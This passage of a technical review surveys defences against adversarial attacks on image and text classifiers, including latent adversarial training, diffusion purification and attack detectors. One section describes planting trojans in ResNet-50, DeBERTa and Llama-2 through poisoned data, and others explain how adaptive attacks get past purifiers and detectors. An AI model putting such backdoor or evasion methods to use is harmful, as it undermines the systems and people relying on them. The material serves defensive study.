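| Uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
| Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 68.19% | 49.33% | 4.18% |

Every penalty helps, but an attacker who can choose among the 12 attacks still succeeds on at least about 94% of images. The noise penalties don't search for the worst case in any set, yet they do about as well as the other penalties on attacks the network never trained on. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the network smoother in general, rather than from lowering the distance in the theory's bound.

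Searching for the worst case has a clearer advantage on known attacks. In L-infinity training, uniform noise lowered accuracy against the training attack from 50.98% to 40.59%, while variation regularisation left it almost unchanged, at 51.53%.

The penalty on the distance from clean scores also helps when a defender fine-tunes a model on a new attack. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an L2-trained network on warping alone, and its accuracy against L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. When they used the penalty in both the initial training and the fine-tuning, accuracy against L2 attacks fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%, and accuracy against warping rose from 54.5% to 61.5% compared with the network trained without it.

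The penalty slows this forgetting but does not stop it. After two more updates, each on a single new attack, accuracy against warping had fallen to 25.77%. It stayed at 58.5% when the updates also included the older attacks. The model updated on both old and new attacks reached 34.92% union accuracy over four attacks after about 27 hours of total training, while training from scratch with the maximum strategy reached 37.44% in 61 hours. Training from scratch also gave better results than the updates on CIFAR-100 and the ten-class ImageNette.

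## Training the representation without attacks on the input

Variation regularisation limits how far an attack can move a network's representation, but it still requires a search for altered inputs during training. Other defences work on the representation more directly, either by perturbing it during training or by trying to give it a more robust structure through pretraining or extra loss terms. All of these defences are based on the assumption that robustness depends on how a network's representation is arranged, and adversarially trained networks can be used to check this.

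### What adversarial training does to a representation

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small networks on attacked images of handwritten digits and three on clean images. The 45 networks cover three one-step attacks at five budgets, with three runs of each combination. For every network, the researchers compared the last hidden layer's representation of 1,000 test images before and after an attack.

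The main measure, displacement, is the average distance an attack moves an image's representation, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. It is calculated on a three-dimensional summary of the layer, which may lose some detail.

Adversarial training made the representation more stable. In all 45 combinations of training attack, test attack and budget, the adversarially trained networks' displacement was no larger than the ordinary network's. But when each network was tested on the attack used in its training, the networks trained on an L-infinity attack lost the least accuracy, although their displacement was the largest of the three adversarially trained groups at medium and higher budgets. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and stability.

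Much of this disagreement probably comes from unequal tests. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, while the study's L-infinity attack moves only the pixel with the steepest gradient that far, and the others in proportion to their gradients. At the same budget, the ordinary network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the L-infinity attack. When every network faced FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy and displacement gave the same ranking:

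| Training | Accuracy lost | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| L-infinity attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

However, the two measures don't improve at the same rate. The L-infinity network achieved 55% of the FGSM network's reduction in displacement, but only 25% of its reduction in lost accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how far the representation is from the boundary between classes. These were small, fully connected networks under one-step attacks, so the exact proportions may not hold for larger ones.

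### Moving the attack inside the network

Latent adversarial training aims to increase the distance to the boundary. It keeps the inner search of adversarial training but applies it to the representation h(x) instead of the input:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the change to the representation and ε is its budget. PGD searches for δ as usual, but each step passes only through g, the part of the network above the perturbation, so the search takes less computation than an attack on the input.

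Casper and colleagues use the perturbation as a stand-in for inputs that the designers failed to think of, and do not expect real attackers to have access to the representation itself. They hypothesize that some failures are hard to trigger from the input but easier to trigger inside the network, where the representation is more compressed and closer to the concepts the network uses.

This could work against a trojan, for example, which is a hidden fault that someone plants by poisoning the training data and that a particular trigger sets off. Suppose one unit t in the representation is 0 on ordinary images and 1 when a certain patch appears, and the margin for the correct class is 2 − 5t. An attacker who may change each pixel by only 8/255 can't draw the patch, so training on input attacks may never expose the fault. An attack on the representation with a budget of 0.5 can raise t to 0.5,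 which lowers the margin from 2 to −0.5. Training on such attacks therefore tends to reduce the weight on t, even though nobody has found the trigger.

The search could also produce representations that have little to do with any input. To limit this, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed values to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed values across all units in the current batch. In the example, if each unit had its own range instead, t would have to stay at 0 in any batch without the patch, and the search would miss the trojan. But clipping doesn't guarantee that a real input could produce the clipped representation, so the network may use some of its capacity to resist states that never occur.

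### What latent training is agnostic about

Apart from the clipping, if a new attack moves h(x) by at most ε, the new representation lies inside the ball that training searched, so the loss can't exceed the worst loss in that ball. This holds whether the attacker warped the image or added snow. Latent training is therefore agnostic about the shape and size of the input change, but specific to a layer, a norm and a budget for the change in the representation.

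The condition fails when the attack moves the representation further than ε. Latent training does not directly prevent this, because its perturbation never passes through the encoder. An encoder could multiply all its outputs by ten, which would make the ε-ball smaller relative to those outputs without making the network any harder to attack from the input. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the perturbation to the spread of each unit's values, which should largely remove this effect, but found no clear difference in results.

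What the method can do also depends on which layer it perturbs. In a ResNet-50, Casper and colleagues perturbed the representation after all the residual blocks, so only average pooling and the final classification layer came after it. In language models they perturbed early layers, layer 3 of 24 in one model and layer 4 of 32 in another. They found that results are sensitive to the choice of layer and that there is no principled way to set the perturbation budget.

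They chose the layers by trying several and comparing clean and robust performance. For text classification, they compared layers on the same task that served as the main test of robustness to human-written attacks. Under MultiRobustBench's rules, those attacks would count as known to the defender, even though none were used in training.

### Images: better than input training, by an unusual measure

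For the image experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on poisoned ImageNet data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data for one epoch with latent training, ordinary adversarial training on the input, or random perturbations of the representation. They tested the resulting models on 18 attacks from the ImageNet-UA collection, which left out FGSM and PGD on pixels.

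They repeated each method with different budgets and saved the network at several points. They then plotted the change in clean accuracy against the change in robust accuracy and measured the area under each method's frontier, the set of saved networks that no other beats on both. Latent training added 1.68 times as much area as input training did. This ratio doesn't show how many attacked images the network classified correctly.

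Every network on the combined frontier came from latent training. Random perturbations of the same size did worse, so searching for the worst-case perturbation seems to matter here. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, noise penalties did about as well as worst-case penalties against unanticipated attacks.

Most of the networks saved during input training were less robust to the held-out attacks than before that training began. This appears to conflict with Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that L-infinity training raised a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 10.0. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because some of their input-trained networks did improve. The attacks in the later experiment were also probably weaker, since a network that starts at 1.6% accuracy has hardly any room to get worse. This may explain part of the difference, because an ordinary network can do better than an adversarially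 trained one on mild distortions, as it did on the random versions of the ImageNet-UA attacks. One epoch of fine-tuning may also have been too little.

### Text: small gains and mixed results

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured. To test robustness, they used texts that people had written to fool such a classifier. Latent training improved the area under the frontier between clean and robust performance by only 1.1% more than the alternative. It did best where the two were most evenly balanced, but other methods did best on other parts of the frontier.

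For the alternative, Casper and colleagues perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the bottom of the network, rather than the text itself, because words change in discrete steps. Embeddings are already a kind of representation, so the experiment compared perturbations at two depths inside the network. This may be one reason why the gap was so small.

They also tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that generates text, using two datasets of desirable and undesirable responses, Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails. They first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans, each of which made it respond to a trigger keyword with a nonsensical sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on desirable examples with each method and measured how well it forgot the undesirable text and the trojans.

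| Experiment | Held-out attacks or undesirable text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Latent training better by 68% | Better by 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| Injury classification | Latent training better by 1.1% | Latent training better by 1.0% |
| Llama-2, Anthropic-HH | No clear difference | Latent training better |
| Llama-2, BeaverTails | Latent training better | Embedding training better |

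The Llama-2 results for trojans are hard to interpret, because the trojans were the same in both experiments and only the surrounding data changed. Under some settings, all three methods strengthened a trojan. A defender can't measure this effect for a trojan nobody has found, so safe settings are hard to choose. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which other latent methods for language models target.

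### Pretraining as a defence

Pretraining on a large collection of images generates no attacks, so it requires no assumptions about an attack's algorithm, shape, size or goal. Any robustness it provides is a by-product of learning a better representation.

The high UA2 of DINOv2, which learned without labels, suggests that by-product can be substantial. The table compares DINOv2 with two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. ConvNeXt-V2-large had no adversarial training, while the smaller ConvNeXt-base was trained on L-infinity attacks at 4/255.

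| Test | DINOv2 ViT-large | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.1% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| JPEG | 14.3% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Elastic | 42.6% | 39.1% | 23.8% |
| Wood | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% |
| Glitch | 17.7% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2% | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| Pixel | 17.2% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 14.2% | 4.0% | 30.2% |
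| Gabor | 29.9% | 23.1% | 12.8% |
| UA2 | 27.7% | 19.2% | 22.3% |

Both pretrained networks beat the adversarially trained one on the same five attacks: Elastic, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel and Gabor. They do much worse under L-infinity and JPEG attacks, which both make small changes to many values at once. Pretraining seems to help most with distortions people can see, and least with finely tuned changes to many values.

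DINOv2 is more accurate than the adversarially trained network on clean images and, on average, against the eight UA2 attacks. By the earlier method for weighing expected attacks, it is also the better choice under attack if fewer than about 11% of attacks are L-infinity and the rest are spread evenly over the eight UA2 attacks. An attacker who can choose would use L-infinity, because APGD reduces DINOv2's accuracy to zero.

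### Size, data and other confounds

DINOv2 differs from the other networks in its architecture, size and training data, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Swin-base, a different modern network with no adversarial training, has a UA2 of 15.2, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50. At least some of the gain in newer networks therefore probably doesn't come from learning without labels.

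Kaufmann and colleagues control for size by comparing the first and second versions of ConvNeXt:

| Parameters | ConvNeXt-V1 UA2 | ConvNeXt-V2 UA2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 | 5.2 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 | 8.5 |

The second version is better at every size, and its smallest network matches a first-version network three times as large. But the second version added both self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

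A larger model or more training data doesn't always raise UA2. ConvNeXt-V2-huge has a UA2 of 17.7, lower than that of the 198-million-parameter network in the table. ConvNeXt-V2-large, when also trained on the much larger ImageNet-22K collection, has 1.5 points more clean accuracy than that network but almost the same UA2, at 19.2.

Data augmentation, which alters training images without searching for harmful changes, can also raise robustness. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another, and it raised a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 6.1. PixMix blends training images with fractals and other patterned pictures. On CIFAR-10 it worked best together with adversarial training:

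| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 95.1% | 15.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3 |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4 |
| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4 |

PixMix raised clean accuracy and UA2 at both budgets. The network trained at 4/255 with PixMix scored higher on both measures than the one trained at 8/255 without it. A defender can therefore combine methods that generate attacks with methods that don't, and may then need a smaller attack budget.

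### Shaping features with attacked images

Some defences add terms to the loss that specify what a good representation should look like. Several of them still train on adversarial examples, although they can sound attack-agnostic because they describe features instead of attacks.

Hotegni and Peitz (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, propose MOREL, which uses PGD to alter every training batch within an L-infinity ball. One term in its loss pulls the features of each clean image and its attacked version towards the same direction. Another pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. After training, the defender removes the extra layers that helped compute these terms. The deployed model is an ordinary network, so a standard white-box attack targets the whole defence without modification.

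MOREL is an addition to existing forms of adversarial training such as TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. MOREL's gains are small. On CIFAR-10, adding it to TRADES raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 79.0% to 80.0%, and its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 49.1% to 49.8%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 3.9 points, but accuracy under PGD fell by 0.4 points.

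Hotegni and Peitz also report AutoAttack results, but these are hard to use. The TRADES network scores 69.6% under AutoAttack and 49.9% under 20-step PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The settings probably differ, or one of the figures is wrong. In any case, these white-box tests cover only attacks on pixel values, so they provide no evidence about warping or other new kinds of change.

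Meta invariance defence trains on several attacks and rehearses for a new one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, start with a pool of known attack algorithms and a fixed teacher network trained on clean images. A student encoder then learns in rounds:

1. Choose all but one of the attacks in the pool and compute the student's loss on images altered by them.
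2. Take one gradient step to make a temporary copy of the student.
3. Compute the temporary copy's loss on the attack left out in step 1.
4. Update the real student to lower both losses.

The loss has three parts. First, the student's features for an attacked image should match the teacher's features for the clean image. Second, when a decoder turns the student's features back into an image, the teacher's features for that image should be similar to its features for the original. Third, the classifier should still give the correct label.

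If J is the loss, x′ an image from the chosen attacks, x″ one from the omitted attack and α the size of the temporary step, the objective is approximately

J(x′) + J(x″) − α ∇J(x′) · ∇J(x″)

The last term is lower when the two gradients point in similar directions. Training therefore favours weights for which an update against the chosen attacks also helps against the omitted one.

Zhang and colleagues call this defence attack-agnostic, but the omitted attack changes from round to round, so training can use every attack in the pool. Their formal objective also limits every attack, known or unknown, to a fixed pixel distance from the original image. The defence is designed to carry over to new algorithms within that limit, but it is still attack-specific because it assumes the shape and size of the perturbation.

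### Compact features without attacks

Dynamic feature aggregation uses no adversarial examples. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Representation via Dynamic Feature Aggregation* that networks are vulnerable because their representations leave too much empty space between training images. They therefore try to make the representation more compact.

They blend two training images, with a random share λ of the first and 1 − λ of the second. The representation of the blend should then match the same blend of the two images' representations:

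h(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) ≈ λh(x₁) + (1 − λ)h(x₂)

An encoder could satisfy this by giving every image the same representation. To prevent that, Liu and colleagues replace the final layer with a classifier whose weight vectors for different classes are at right angles, and freeze those weights during training.

The paper presents a proof that this objective makes the encoder smooth. But the objective only trains the encoder to behave linearly between training images, and a linear encoder can still have very large weights, so a small change to the input could move the representation a long way.

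The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with free adversarial training for comparison. The two rows for the Carlini-Wagner attack use different values of c, the weight the attack gives to causing an error relative to keeping the change small.

| Test | Ordinary training | Feature aggregation | Free adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 38.0% | 74.2% | 49.0% |
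| PGD, 8 steps, 4/255 | 0.9% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
| PGD, 16 steps, 4/255 | 0.3% | 22.1% | 66.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 0.01 | 11.1% | 81.4% | 87.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 0.05 | 0.4% | 74.7% | 67.2% |

The main result is an average accuracy of 56.9% over the five attacks, but feature aggregation does much worse against PGD. Increasing PGD from 8 to 16 steps lowers the accuracy of feature aggregation by ten points, to 22.1%, and that of adversarial training by less than half a point. More steps would probably reduce the 22.1% further. Liu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or an attack designed for their defence.

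The Carlini-Wagner results may also overstate the gain. Liu and colleagues added the new classifier to another blending method, Manifold Mixup, without feature aggregation. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack at c = 0.05 rose from 11.1% to 54.0%, while accuracy under 8-step PGD fell from 8.0% to 5.8%. The new classifier limits every class score to between −1 and 1, so causing an error probably counts for less in the attack's objective at a given value of c, and an adaptive attacker would increase c to compensate.

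Information-bottleneck penalties also encourage a compact representation without requiring attacks. They increase the training loss as h(x) retains more information about the input x, while the usual loss term preserves the information needed to predict the label. The penalty is meant to make the network discard details an attacker could exploit. But compression alone doesn't make a network robust. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier reduces 3,072 numbers to one of ten labels, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and PGD can still change that label.

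### Robustness from oscillating units

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for a method that trains without attacks. The method, oscillatory predictive learning, changes both the network and its pretraining.

Each unit in the network is an oscillator, represented by a vector of length 1. In two dimensions, this is an arrow that can point in any direction around a circle. The network repeatedly updates each arrow using the input and the neighbouring arrows:

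x ← normalise( x + γ [ Ωx + P(y + ΣJx′) ] )

Here Ω rotates the arrow, y is the signal from the input, and J weights the neighbouring arrows x′. P removes the part of the signal that would only lengthen the arrow, and γ is the step size.

For example, suppose an attack turns an arrow to 40°, while the combined signal from the input and the neighbours has length 1 and points to 0°. With no rotation and a step size of 0.5, one update brings the arrow back to about 22°. Connected units can therefore correct a disturbance to one of them if the learned weights align their arrows.

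During pretraining, the network learns to predict the representation of one altered view of an image from another. Habibi and colleagues then fine-tune it with labels. The oscillators start in random positions, so the network's output varies from run to run. For this reason, they test the network with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs.

On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the network had 86.8% clean accuracy and 76.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained model had 73.7% robust accuracy, but it was tested with a different version of AutoAttack, so the two figures are not directly comparable. PGD examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50, without using the network's gradients, reduced its accuracy to 70.6%. When a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, it suggests gradient masking, and Habibi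 and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower robust accuracy further.

Other checks were more reassuring. The model kept 81.8% accuracy under Square Attack, and PGD became more effective with more steps. But none of these attacks was designed specifically for oscillating units.

The weaker AutoAttack result also affects the estimated benefit of pretraining:

| Network | AutoAttack, averaged gradients | Examples made for ResNet-50 |
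|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.3% | n/a |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 0.2% | n/a |
| Oscillators | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 76.6% | 70.6% |

Under AutoAttack, predictive pretraining appears to add 11.7 points to the oscillator network. The gain is only 5.6 points when we use whichever attack is stronger against each network. On an ordinary ResNet-50, predictive pretraining gave no protection against L-infinity attacks.

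Habibi and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the attack during training. They tested it against pixel-distance attacks, random noise and common image corruptions, but not against optimised warping or snow, so its robustness to unanticipated kinds of attack remains unknown.

It is also very sensitive to the dimension of the oscillators. With four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that an attacker can't move them independently, while four dimensions give an attacker enough freedom to get around the defence. Another possible explanation, less favourable to the defence, is that the two-dimensional network merely gives attacks a less useful gradient. An attack designed specifically for the oscillators could help distinguish between these explanations.

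## Cleaning, detecting and certifying inputs at test time

A defender can also act on each input when it arrives instead of changing how the classifier learns. Some defences try to remove the perturbation, and others reject inputs that look altered. A third approach adds random noise to the input and proves that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Researchers often call these defences attack-agnostic because many need no adversarial examples during training.

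### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives ordinary images with Gaussian noise added at many different levels and learns to predict that noise. A purifier uses the trained model as follows:

1. Mix the input x with random noise z to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises.
2. Run the model backwards from that level, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step, until a clean-looking image remains.
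3. Give this image to the classifier.

Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs an attack during training. Instead, the defender assumes that the noise will mask the perturbation but not the content of the image. Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content. When they increased the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose at first. They add that a defender without adversarial examples can't properly validate the noise level. A defender who picks the level that works best against PGD is treating PGD as a known attack.

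The noise doesn't completely hide the perturbation. After 100 steps of the schedule that Lee and Kim used, the noise on each colour value is about five times as large as a change of 8/255. But an attacker coordinates the changes to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and together they can move it by an L2 distance of 1.74, which is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Purification therefore works only if the diffusion model doesn't preserve the attacker's pattern, and an attacker who knows the model can search for one that it preserves.

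### How far the purifiers fell

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known purifier, DiffPure, in 2022. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With a plain ResNet-50, DiffPure also reached about 70% accuracy against both L-infinity and L2 attacks. It had not been trained on either kind of attack, so it seemed to resist unanticipated attacks much better than adversarially trained networks did.

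These results depended on how well the attacks could compute gradients through the purifier. Ordinary gradient computation stores every intermediate image, which takes too much memory when purification has dozens or hundreds of steps. DiffPure's evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the gradient with a numerical solver, but the solver introduces errors. *DiffAttack* (2023) also attributes AutoAttack's failures to vanishing or exploding gradients and the purifier's randomness.

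Lee and Kim replaced the long purification with a shorter one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, and computed gradients directly through it. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random purifications, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%, from 74.38% under an attack that used adjoint gradients. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell to 24.06%, from 75.59% under an attack that only approximated the purifier's gradient.

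In the same study, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, so this standard benchmark attack was much weaker here than PGD with averaged gradients. The difference was small for L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, where DiffPure kept 79.45% under PGD and 81.70% under AutoAttack.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the need to shorten the purification. Their attack saves the intermediate images and random noise outside the computation graph. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and passing the gradient to the step before. This gives the exact gradient, and graphics memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the attack needs more computation.

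The table tracks DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10. The 2024 figure comes from *ADBM* (2024), which reports DiffPure's original result as 71.29%, not 70.64%, so the rows aren't exactly comparable.

| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD through a shortened purification | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | A stronger adaptive attack | 45.83% |
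| Du and colleagues, 2026 | APGD with exact gradients | 42.75% |

Du and colleagues also tested a purifier that uses a different kind of diffusion model, which kept 35.29% accuracy, and one based on an energy function, which kept 6.08%. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, and Bartoldson and colleagues' best model had 73.7% under AutoAttack.

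Randomness can distort these measurements in either direction. When Du and colleagues classified one purified copy of each image, the DiffPure-style defence had 89.00% clean and 45.69% robust accuracy. Averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 copies raised clean accuracy to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy to 42.75%. The average tends to give the label that most purified copies receive, so it removes occasional mistakes on clean images and occasional correct answers on attacked ones. Against a weaker attack, averaging raised accuracy from 55.49% to 61.57%.

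Evaluation has improved unevenly since then. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 random samples per step. *NADD* (2026) acknowledges that adjoint gradients can overstate robustness, but notes that full gradients take a lot of computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from purification and reports 69.08% at 8/255. The attack behind that result used approximate gradients, the kind that made GDMP look three times as robust as it was, so a test with exact gradients could lower that figure considerably.

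Purification also relies on removing the perturbation, which limits the kinds of perturbation it can handle. An attack called DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of a pixel-distance norm. *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. These changes resemble the variation in natural images, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* proposes a purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust to this attack. *NAPPure* (2025) tests purification against patches and spatial distortion, which also differ from small added noise.

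### Purification with tensor networks

A diffusion purifier also relies on inputs resembling its training data. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), putting a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 in front of a CIFAR-100 classifier reduced clean accuracy from 81.86% to 38.09%. The purifier tended to turn unfamiliar objects into ones from the ten classes in its training data.

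Their alternative uses no generative model and no training images. A tensor network represents an image as a product of many small arrays, which can't hold every detail if the arrays are small enough. The method works on one input at a time:

1. Enlarge the image if necessary, then average neighbouring pixels to make a half-size version.
2. Fit a tensor network to this version, and enlarge the result to use as a starting point.
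3. Fit a full-size image y while keeping it close to that starting point.
4. Classify y.

Averaging pixels makes the perturbation more like Gaussian noise, which tensor methods remove well. But an ordinary full-size fit would copy the perturbation back from the input x. Lin and colleagues therefore minimise

‖x − (y + δ)‖₂ + ‖y₀ − y‖₂

where y₀ is the enlarged starting point and δ is an allowance for the difference between x and y. A short search chooses δ at each step of the fit, within a limit of 0.1 per value. Despite this inner search, the method never needs to know which attack altered the image.

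The table compares defences of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| L2 training | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% |
| Perceptual training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| Tensor-network purification | 88.3% | 73.2% | 67.0% |

Tensor-network purification averages 70.1% across the two norms, 26.45 points more than the best adversarially trained network in the table. But the table's scores for DiffPure match those originally reported for it, not those from later evaluations, so a similar score in this test is weak evidence of robustness.

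Lin and colleagues also ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 samples per step, on 512 images. In describing the attacks, they don't explain how the gradient passes through the fitting procedure. Purifying one CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 seconds, so the 4,000 purifications needed to attack one image would take over 13 hours, even before computing gradients. It therefore seems doubtful that the attack differentiated through the whole fitting procedure. Lin and colleagues argue that the lack of fixed parameters makes the method harder to attack, but an attacker may be able to differentiate through the fitting steps, as Du and colleagues did through diffusion.

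The results also depend heavily on the classifier. Under the same L-infinity attack, accuracy was 55.27% with a plain WideResNet and 73.2% with a plain ResNet-50. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting in the WideResNet. Replacing the WideResNet with an adversarially trained classifier raised accuracy to 72.85%, but that classifier already reached 67.73% without purification, so most of the combination's robustness came from training on attacks.

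### Two kinds of detector

A detector flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them or send them to a person. One kind learns from examples of known attacks, which makes it attack-specific. The other learns only from clean data and flags inputs that don't fit it. MagNet, for example, trains a network to compress and rebuild clean images, then flags inputs that the network rebuilds poorly. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's representation lies from those typical of each class.

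A detector built using only clean data can still miss some attacks. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) set the Mahalanobis detector to flag about 15% of clean training images. It flagged 95.3% of PGD examples but only 13.3% of images rotated by 8 degrees, which is no better than flagging images at random.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, build a detector from CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They add a small trainable network to its image encoder and learn a prompt for its text encoder. They describe the method as attack-agnostic anomaly detection based on clean images. However, they fine-tune the detector on labelled clean and attacked faces, so it belongs to the first kind.

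They trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on eight to see whether it generalises. These are some of the detection accuracies. TIFGSM is a variant of FGSM, and TIPIM alters a face to disguise the person's identity.

| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95% | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% |
| PGD | 99.84% | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% |
| TIPIM | 98.84% | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% |

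The lowest figure, 94.47%, understates the decline. In that case, macro-F1, which weights clean and attacked images equally, fell to 84.39%. All eight attacks use gradients to make changes too small to notice, so the test covers new algorithms much better than new kinds of perturbation.

Kaul and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks. Their detector scales each pixel value to a whole number, then uses a secret bit to decide whether to round it up or down to the next prime. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector compares an image's neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in the classifier's representation, and a second classifier learns which differences indicate an attack.

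After training on FGSM and PGD, the detector had 97.5% accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner attack, 93.5% on Square Attack, 95.5% on a spatial attack and 95% on patches. The spatial and patch attacks change the shape of the perturbation, so these results are stronger evidence of generalisation than the CLIP results. A simpler detector, which smooths the image and checks whether the prediction changes, did slightly better on Square Attack, at 94.5%.

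False alarms could still be a problem in practice. The detector caught every patch attack but, judging by its figures, it also flagged about 10% of clean images. If attackers altered 100 out of 10,000 images, the detector would flag those 100 and about 1,000 clean ones.

### Attacking the detector and the classifier together

An adaptive attacker looks for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, usually by adding a penalty for detection to the attack's objective. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks routinely bypass earlier detectors.

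Their own adaptive attacks reduced detection accuracy to between 84% and 90%. The attacker in these tests knows the architecture but not the secret bits, and so averages over guesses about them. It is reasonable to assume that a random key stays secret. But the attacker tries to keep the image's features close to the original ones, and an attack that directly targeted the second classifier's decision could be stronger.

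The guarantee in the paper's title bounds the error rate only if clean and attacked images differ by a positive margin in how their neighbourhoods compare. An adaptive attacker tries to shrink that margin, and the theorem does not rule out a margin of zero.

Florian Tramèr gave a more general reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). He proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε could build a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Here, a robust detector means a system that accepts and correctly classifies a clean image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. The new classifier works as follows:

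1. Given an input z, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the label that the original system gives that point.

Suppose z is an altered version of a clean image x, at most ε/2 away. The search will find an accepted point, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. The point it finds may not be x, but it lies within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted this point, its label must be correct.

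The search would take far too long to run in practice, so the proof doesn't rule out useful detectors, but it can be used to check claims about them. A system with 90% robust detection accuracy at 8/255, counting rejected clean images as errors, could be turned into a very slow classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined implied classifiers far more robust than any known, which suggests that the detectors' evaluations were too weak.

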